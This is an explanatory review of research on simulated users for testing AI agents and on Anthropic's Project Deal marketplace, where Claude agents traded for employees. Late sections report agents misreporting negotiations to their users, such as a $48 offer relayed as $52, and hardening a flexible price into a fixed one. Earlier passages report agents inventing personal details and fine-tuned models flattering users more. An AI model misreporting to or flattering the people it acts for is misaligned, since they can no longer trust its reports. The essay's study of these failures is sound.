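Each simulated user in this test has a goal, a persona and three preferences. The goal is to solve a problem that the agent cannot see, such as a maths question. The persona is a short description of an invented person. The preferences are rules for how the agent should behave, such as ending each answer with the key points. If the agent's message is helpful and follows the rules, the simulated user adds to a hidden draft of the solution. If the message breaks a rule, the simulated user states the rule and leaves the draft unchanged.

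Mehri and colleagues had their agents write notes about the user after each conversation and store them in memory. For the largest model they tested, this cut corrections from 2.98 to 1.96 per conversation and raised the share of problems solved from 41.8% to 46.4%.

A fixed list makes preferences easier to learn than they are in real life. Like the simulated clothes shoppers, these users never change their minds, and they also object in plain words. A real person might leave without objecting, or might want long explanations when studying and short ones at work. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users lack such implicit, changing and context-dependent preferences. The test is harder than real life in one way, because people can usually learn something from an answer even if they dislike its format.

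The study with real people only partly fills this gap. Memory did help, and by the third coding conversation the median length was 6 turns with it and 10 without. But participants were enforcing preferences they had adopted for the study, so the study shows that an agent can remember rules people state, not that it can discover their own tastes.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of test for a personalisation system called VARS. The 60 simulated users averaged 43 rules each. One, a software engineer, wanted no more than three sentences in reply to a "quick question", but a detailed derivation when the topic was complex mathematics.

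VARS extracts such rules from the conversation and stores each as a condition and an action. When a new request arrives, it finds relevant rules and adjusts their ranking using two lists of numbers that represent the user, one that carries over between conversations and one that resets for each. VARS updates both lists after the user's next message, counting words like "thanks" in favour of the rules it just used and words like "redo" against them.

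Across 3,600 conversations, VARS solved 55.2% of the problems, compared with 54.3% for an agent without memory. Its simulated users wrote 17% less, so the main benefit was saving users effort. The researchers had written the users' preferences in the same condition-and-action form that VARS stores, which probably made them easier to capture. VARS also depends on what users say when they are pleased or annoyed. Hao and colleagues warn that if simulated users are unrealistically patient or complain in formulaic ways, the gains could look larger or smaller than they would be with people.

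### Putting people into a customer-service test

The tau-bench benchmark lets researchers replace a simulated user with a person and leave everything else unchanged. It has 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. A language model normally plays the customer. The agent can search and change the company's database and has to follow the company's policies. A program then checks whether the final database is correct.

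Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers, with three attempts at each task. They compared these people with 31 simulators, using the same GPT-5.2 agent throughout. The simulators' style was often quite different, as these figures for GPT-4o show:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
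|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, as the simulated user, gave the same details in full sentences. It finished the task in three turns, while the participant took eight.

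Zhou and colleagues summarise such differences in an index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores. Four cover how customers talk: their style, how they share information, how they ask for clarification and how they react when something goes wrong. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the ratings it receives. For each feature of the conversation, if *M* is its rate among simulated customers and *H* its rate among people, then

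match = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o's rate of polite messages therefore scores 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. On the full index, the best simulator scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of participants with each other. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The conversation scores compare group averages, so even a perfect conversation score would not show that a simulator could imitate a particular customer.

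The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher rates to simulators giving the agent complete information early and staying cooperative when it makes mistakes.

Simulators also overrated how human the agent seemed. GPT-5.1 rated the agent in the same conversations as the participants, and its scores for human likeness were 1.11 points higher than theirs on a three-point scale. A developer who relied on these scores could miss that customers find an agent robotic. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

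The benchmark's own check is also imperfect. In 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures, participants thought the agent had succeeded. Some participants may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong order, but other researchers have also found faults in tau-bench's tasks and scoring.

Asking the simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

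### Whether simulators make agents look better

Two months earlier, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) reported in *Lost in Simulation* that simulators sometimes make agents look worse. They first changed only the simulator, keeping GPT-4o as the agent in all 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between tests could mistake the nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

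They then chose 18 tasks for people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To cover a range of difficulty, they had run each task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks for each number of successes, from zero to five. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with US participants. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success with US participants on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

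Part of the underestimate probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about 33% of the time. Some of the tasks with no successes were probably like this and would have looked easier if tested again, no matter who played the customer. The difficulty levels were also unstable, since 11 of the 18 tasks changed level when the researchers told the simulator to be less polite.

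Simulation made the agents look better overall in both studies. On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated users and 45.2% with US participants, a gap of about 5 points. In the larger study, the gap was up to 14 points. The agents, tasks and simulators differed, so developers can't use either figure to correct simulated results elsewhere.

The 5-point average also combines groups with very different results. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who mostly used Standard American English, almost exactly the rate the simulator implied, but only 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who mostly used African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people over 55, the gap was almost 19 points, although one of the groups compared had only 22 participants in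 that age range.

Seshadri and colleagues also averaged the gap between simulated and human success across the difficulty levels, ignoring its direction. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the average gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gaps for Kenyan and Nigerian participants fell in between. Some of this gap is noise, because with 40 people doing four tasks each, even a simulator that matched the true success rates would show a gap of about 5 points. The agent's success rates with participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly from its rates with young Americans.

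The people in both studies were imperfect stand-ins for customers too, since they had to act out somebody else's wishes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Participants may have forgotten part of their instructions, whereas someone who wants red luggage is unlikely to forget the colour. Agents might therefore do better with real customers, but real customers may not have decided what they want, which would make the agent's job harder.

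### People who came back after two years

*PRISM-X* tested models on people's own tastes. In 2025, its researchers brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers for the PRISM data two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an unchanged Llama model
- a pooled model, fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings
- a personalised model, fine-tuned on the same ratings but with a separate code for each person
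- a prompted model, which received a description of the person

The personal code is a short series of learned numbers placed before the person's message. Training adjusts both these numbers and the model's general weights to make answers the person preferred more likely than answers they rejected. Each code is a different mixture of the same components, so the model can apply what it learns from one person to others with similar tastes.

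Participants held four sets of conversations: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. They first chose between the four models' replies to the same message. After talking to each model further, they ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|
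| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unchanged | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The pooled model had no information about who the user was, but its ratings rose by three-quarters as much as the personalised model's. The remaining 1.5-point difference was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each model first after the full conversations was not. In hypothetical bids, participants offered 43 cents a week more for the personalised model than for the unchanged one, and 33 cents more for the pooled model.

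Fine-tuning also made the models' first replies longer, and people were more likely to choose longer replies. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a clear advantage over the unchanged one, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. The personal codes may therefore have captured some tastes beyond length. The prompted model's poor result was largely due to its short replies. The study also used small models and simple prompts, so a description might still help a leading assistant.

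Fine-tuning also made the models flatter people more and more likely to present themselves as friends, which may not be good for users. Participants rated the models higher for both traits, but a conversation of a few minutes can't show whether they would still like these traits after a year.

The ratings were two years old, but when participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that it still described their preferences. This may overstate how stable their views were, since people can be reluctant to disown their own words. Nearly half edited the statement when they had the chance, though usually only a little.

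### A simulator for each participant

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of each person, giving it the person's demographics, values and written wishes for AI. In one version, GPT-4o read that person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

Both versions came close to people's overall ranking of the models, and their estimates of the models' strengths correlated with people's at 0.99 and 0.98. But there were only four models, and the version that read people's conversations ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, so a developer who used it would have reached the wrong conclusion about whether personal codes help.

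Individual judgments were much less accurate:

| Method of predicting a person's favourite | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% |

Always guessing the most popular model is a tougher baseline. The researchers' estimates imply that people ranked the personalised model first about a third of the time, so guessing it every time would have done as well as GPT-4o did after its own conversations. Even when GPT-4o had read what people said, it closed only about a fifth of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency. The survey twins had a similar weakness.

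Some of the errors came from the order in which GPT-4o saw the models. After its own conversations, it ranked the model it saw first as best 44.9% of the time and the one it saw last 7.2% of the time. People's choices depended much less on the order. Developers could reduce this error by repeating each judgment with the models in different orders.

The conversations are harder to fix. GPT-4o tended to raise general topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while people also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. On a ten-point scale of flattery towards the assistant, people averaged 1.18 and the simulated users 3.41.

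This changed how the assistants behaved. They tended to flatter more in their next reply after a person became more flattering, but less after a simulated user did. A developer using simulated users to look for escalating flattery could therefore miss it. GPT-4o is an old model, and *PRISM-X* used a fairly basic prompt, so better simulators may be possible. But in the customer-service study, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

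### How assistant training affects imitation

One likely reason is that developers train models to be good assistants, and good assistants don't behave like typical users. A base model has learned only to continue text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason correctly or handle images. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people in psychology experiments.

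They measured how much probability a model gave to each person's actual response:

error = −log(probability of the person's response)

Suppose someone is asked to press E if a word exists and R if it doesn't, and they press E. A model that gave E an 80% chance has an error of 0.22, while one that gave it 40% has an error of 0.92. A model can therefore score well by correctly predicting a person's mistakes.

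Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. These effects are small but seem to be growing. Across four generations of the Qwen models, the gap for instruction training rose from 0.02 to 0.16, even though the base models became better at predicting people.

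The response that post-trained models gave the highest probability matched people's actual response less often than it did for base models. Overconfidence alone would not change which response ranks highest, so it is not the whole explanation. The gap between base and post-trained models was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers removes some of the human errors that base models had learned from text.

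Telling the models a person's age, education, nationality and questionnaire answers made almost no difference to their predictions. This is weaker evidence against personas than it sounds, because the models could already see the person's earlier responses in the same session, which may have contained most of what the extra facts could reveal about how someone would play a gambling game.

Psych-201 can't show how much of the problem with simulated customers comes from post-training, because its experiments involve tasks such as judging words and choosing between lotteries rather than arguing with an airline. Developers also can't simply use a base model, since a simulated customer has to follow complicated instructions. Zhou and colleagues think agents succeeded less often with the specialised simulators than with people because the simulators had difficulty following instructions.

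Different training might help with both problems. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in earlier experiments. It predicted responses in new experiments 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model. Training a model on what people do, including their mistakes, can therefore make it more like them. Nobody has yet shown that this produces a convincing simulated customer.

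### Jobs that simulated users can still do

Simulation works well for finding basic faults in an agent. Because developers wrote the simulated engineer's list of rules, they can check whether the agent recorded the rule about quick questions, applied it only to quick questions and didn't invent other rules. They can't check a real person's preferences this way. If an agent forgets a rule that a simulated user has stated five times, the developers can fix the fault before asking anyone to spend an hour with the agent.

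Simulated users can also help rule out much weaker designs. In *PRISM-X*, they correctly ranked the prompted model last. Researchers still need human participants to measure small differences between designs or to establish how well an agent serves a particular group. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. If the agent learns preferences, those people should draw on their own tastes and purchases, because a participant acting out a list of rules has the same limitation as a simulator.

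## Claude agents that traded for 69 Anthropic employees

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell personal belongings for them. The employees had their own tastes and things to sell, so nobody had to invent preferences for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents learned about the employees from interviews of less than ten minutes and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

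### Nineteen ping-pong balls

Claude interviewed people about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for each person's agent, and gave everyone $100 to spend. The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform, where software randomly gave them turns to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading began, people could not approve deals, and agents could not ask them anything.

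Anthropic ran four markets with the same people. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges. Participants saw their results from all four and answered a survey before they learned which one was real.

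One participant, Mikaela, told the agent it could buy itself one gift for less than $5. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls that a colleague called Shy was selling, and explained that they were a present. Shy's agent agreed. Trades in this market were carried out for real, so Shy brought in the balls, and Anthropic now keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf.

The agent did what Mikaela had asked, but almost any gift for less than $5 would have met her request. Most buyers want something more specific. Their agent might ignore their instructions, bargain badly or buy something they don't want, and avoiding one of these mistakes is little evidence that it will avoid the others.

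### Cowboys and hard bargainers

Rowan asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the agent kept this up throughout. But when it advertised for a bike, it said it had up to $100 to spend, which revealed Rowan's limit to every seller. Celine, a colleague, had a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. Her agent suggested about $75, Rowan's offered $55, and they settled on $65. The advertisement also said that Rowan would take a unicycle. Rowan may have told the interviewer this, or the agent may have made it up to suit the character, and sellers could not have known which.

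Other participants gave instructions about tactics. One wanted to seem nice to colleagues, while another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic had Claude read the interviews to identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining. These sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found a difference of only about $1, which could be due to chance. The price a seller named seems to have mattered more than the tone they requested. Sellers gave that price in answer to an interview question, and such answers can depend on how the interviewer asks.

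Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than these instructions, but its figures for buyers are too imprecise to show this. Buyers who asked their agents to be aggressive paid an estimated 56 cents more per item, with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a margin of error of almost $4 in either direction. The instruction could therefore have saved buyers more than $3 per item, which is more than the better model saved them on average.

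Still, there are other reasons to doubt that toughness helps. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that warmer agents tended to do better in a competition where people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. According to MIT Sloan, the competition drew entrants from more than 40 countries and included more than 180,000 negotiations. Setting firm limits doesn't always work either, since some agents in tests described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* broke the constraints that users had set.

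### Opus against Haiku

Because Anthropic assigned models at random in the two mixed markets, it could compare how well they bargained for the same people:

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |

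The price differences are large relative to the median item price of $12 and the average of about $20. One lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $35 when Haiku was. Opus asked for $60 and several agents bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer negotiated it down. Stanford HAI reports a smaller gap in simulated retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more.

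Some of Opus's advantage may come from finding better trading partners rather than haggling. Anthropic's price estimates include only completed deals, and agents chose whom to deal with. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the estimates overstate how much more it would have got from the same buyer.

Celine's agent sold the bike to Rowan's agent both times, for $65 when Celine's agent used Opus and $38 when it used Haiku. Celine lost $27 by having the weaker model, but Rowan saved the same amount. Neither price shows whether Rowan wanted a folding bike in need of repair. Closing more deals isn't necessarily an advantage either, because a person who makes two extra purchases is better off only if they wanted them.

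### Seventeen people out of 28

Anthropic asked people to rank their four sets of purchases and sales, which was its closest measure of what they wanted. Twenty-eight of those who answered had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku.

If the model made no difference to people's preferences, 28 rankings would split at least this unevenly by chance 34% of the time. So the rankings don't show whether people preferred what Opus got them or were indifferent. Even if 61% of all such users preferred the Opus results, the same share as in the experiment, a study of 28 people would reach the usual standard of significance only about one time in six, because it would need at least 20 of them on one side.

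Anthropic also asked people to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where the two ends of the scale stood for deals that cheated opposite sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. But an average near 4 could also come from deals that seemed unfair in opposite directions. People may also call a deal fair because the price is reasonable, even if they have no use for the item.

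When participants met to exchange their goods, one found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had arrived at "such an accurate model of someone's preferences." The agent may well have been right about his taste, although one coincidence among 186 deals is weak evidence. But how much people want something depends on what they already have, and most snowboarders have little use for a second identical snowboard.

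Conversely, an agent can get the right result while saying false things about the person it represents. One participant's agent offered a free day with her dog. While the agents discussed it, the one acting for a colleague, Alé, apologised for a delay, blaming a move to a new home and mentioning a "conversation-starting chair". Anthropic calls such details confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The agents still arranged the visit, and it took place. The invented details did no harm, but a made-up allergy or deadline could have changed the deal.

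### What satisfaction leaves out

Of the 69 participants, 52 finished the survey. Participants said they were broadly satisfied with their agents, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. But they were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, and they were spending money the company had given them.

Even among ordinary customers, satisfaction would be weak evidence that an agent understood their preferences. Many people would be pleased with a popular novel for $3, so an agent could earn good ratings by buying well-liked things cheaply without learning anything about the person it represents. Ratings of purchases also don't account for better items the agent overlooked. The market had more than 500 items, and few people are likely to have read every listing to check for something they would have loved that their agent had missed. People may also defend a result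 simply because it is presented as theirs, as participants in the choice blindness experiments defended photographs they had rejected.

The survey also came before the exchange, so people rated a list of trades rather than things they had taken home. In the simulated shop, buyers at that stage rated the two chatbots almost the same, although one led to far more regret.

A better test would have asked each participant, before the market opened, to state privately the most they would pay for each of 40 listings, while their agent predicted the answers from the interview alone. The researchers could then have compared the agent's predictions with the average answer for each listing and with the person's own answers a week later. Asking about things the person already owned would have exposed the snowboard problem.

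After trading, participants could have rated their own purchases and those an agent had made for a colleague, without being told which were which. If they liked the colleague's nearly as much, their satisfaction with their own would owe little to the interview. A call a month later could have shown whether they were still using what they bought. Comparing the two all-Opus markets offers another check, because an agent that understands someone's preferences should tend to buy similar things for them both times, as far as competition from other buyers allows.

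### Writing instructions to buy and sell a car

Project Deal can't fully separate people's preferences from their skill at explaining them, since two participants could get different results because they wanted different things. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra removed most of this difficulty by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for one agent that would buy a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it and another that would sell it. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000.

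Any price between $18,000 and $22,000 left both sides better off, so they were bargaining over how to split $4,000. At $20,500, the seller would gain $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. Without a deal, neither gained anything. The researchers averaged what each person's two agents gained and paid that person a thousandth of the average as a bonus, so an average gain of $2,000 earned $2. They showed participants examples of good and bad instructions and let them run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

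If instructions didn't matter, only the randomness of the language model would separate one person's results from another's. They varied far more systematically than that. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk by Imas, records these shares of the variation in outcomes:

| Possible explanation | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Which person wrote the instructions | 73% |
| Differences in the text of the instructions | 63% |
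| Measured traits of the writer, such as demographics and negotiating experience | 17% |

The shares overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. The agents had no information about who wrote their instructions, so a person's identity could affect the outcome only through the text. Imas and colleagues measured differences in the text using embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A model with so many numbers can fit some of the variation by chance, so the 63% may be somewhat high.

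People who bargained directly with each other mostly split the gain evenly. The agents' results also clustered around an even split, but many were zero, and they were at least as spread out as people's, so delegating to the same technology did not make outcomes more equal. The gender gap reversed between the two kinds of bargaining. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's goal effectively, and warns that this ability could become a new source of inequality.

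People given the same goal can still have different preferences. Someone who dislikes haggling may write gentler instructions even when it costs them part of a $2 bonus. But participants' taste in cars could not have mattered, and the agent did not have to discover their goal. They still got very different results. Even if an interview identifies someone's goal correctly, the instructions it produces may serve that goal badly.

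This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where the model mattered and aggressive instructions apparently didn't. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference. One possible reason is that a better model helps most when the other side has a worse one, so if both sides improve together, neither gains much in a contest over a fixed $4,000. Imas and colleagues' participants also wrote a whole strategy themselves, whereas Claude interviewed Anthropic's employees and Anthropic turned their answers into instructions, which could have evened out differences in writing skill. Anthropic tested only one feature of the instructions, aggressiveness, so other features could still matter.

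### When the interview doesn't say

A ten-minute interview can't cover everything, so an agent will often face choices that the user's answers don't settle. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can detect such gaps. They gave four models lists of preferences and asked questions, only some of which could be answered from the lists.

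A ranking of single items doesn't determine which sets of items a person prefers. Someone who ranks a bike first, then a lamp, a rug and a vase might still prefer the lamp and rug to the bike and vase, perhaps because their flat is empty. On questions like this, all four models almost always picked the set containing the top-ranked item, even when the choice was between that item alone and 20 lower-ranked items. Few answers mentioned that this was an assumption, and the results barely changed when the researchers gave credit to those that did.

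Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as an option made the models better at recognising when information was missing, but on one task Claude Sonnet 4.5 began choosing it even when the list contained the answer. Letting the models write programs eliminated mistakes caused by long lists but did not help with comparisons like the one between the bike and the lamp, because the models wrote their assumption into the program. Telling them not to make assumptions did not reliably help either.

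These were abstract exercises, and newer models may do better. An agent in a market also can't hold off every time it doesn't know a preference. Buying Rowan a folding bike meant assuming that Rowan would put up with repairs, and not buying it would have meant assuming that Rowan wouldn't. An agent can reasonably guess as long as it keeps track of which preferences are guesses, so that it knows what to ask about if it gets the chance.

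### Checking back before the deal closes

Anthropic's agents could not consult their users while negotiating. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such contact in 11,200 negotiations, using eight models and seven bargaining games. In some negotiations, the agent received a full description of what its user wanted and then worked alone. In others, it had to learn this by talking to the user. It could consult the user throughout, and the user had to approve the final deal. A language model played the user.

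| User's involvement | Change in payout compared with no user |
|---|---|
| Consulted throughout | +13.7% |
| Consulted at the start only | +7.0% |
| Present, but leaves everything to the agent | −0.3% |

Agents with a user did better mostly by bargaining harder. They made smaller concessions and held out longer, averaging 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. The gain does not show that consultation filled gaps in the agents' knowledge, since the agents working alone already had the full description. The biggest gains came in games about a single sum of money. In two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently, consultation had no significant effect on payouts. That is still somewhat encouraging, because agents that had to ask what their user valued did about as well as agents that had the exact values from the start.

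Agents also misled their users during consultation in 14.3% of games, most often by misreporting the negotiation. One agent, for example, told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal. Misleading users did not bring higher payouts.

Agents with a user were also more likely to present a flexible preference as a fixed one, doing so in 17.4% of negotiations, compared with 2.9% when the agent worked alone. An agent can misrepresent what its user wants even when it understands it. For example, one user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable.

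Real people may also reject good advice. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. An AI system recommended trades in one game, commented on players' own proposals in another, and could act for players in a third if they let it. Players' preferences were again a poor guide to how well an assistant served them. The system that recommended trades was the favourite of 44% of players, and only 19% preferred the one that acted for them, but groups made significantly more money only when they could delegate. With the other two systems, people often changed or ignored suggestions that were better on average than their own.

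The experimenters had told the system exactly what each chip was worth to each player, so when people overrode it they had little to add. The owner of the snowboard knew something that his agent didn't. Checking back is more valuable in his situation, though it still takes time. As a rough rule, an agent should ask when

probability that the deal is a mistake × loss from the mistake > cost of interrupting the principal

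Suppose there was a 20% chance that Rowan didn't want a bike that needed repairs, and Rowan could have resold it for $40. The expected loss from buying it for $65 would be $5, so a question that took a dollar's worth of Rowan's time would be worth asking. At the same 20% chance, the expected loss on the ping-pong balls would be at most 60 cents.

In Project Deal, asking people to approve every deal would not have taken much of their time. Each of the 186 deals had two sides, so there would have been about five approvals per person. Consulting people on every offer and counteroffer would have taken far longer, and an agent waiting for a reply might have lost the deal to a faster one. A request for approval should show the listing and the agreed price directly from the marketplace, because someone who sees only the agent's summary could approve a deal that nobody offered.
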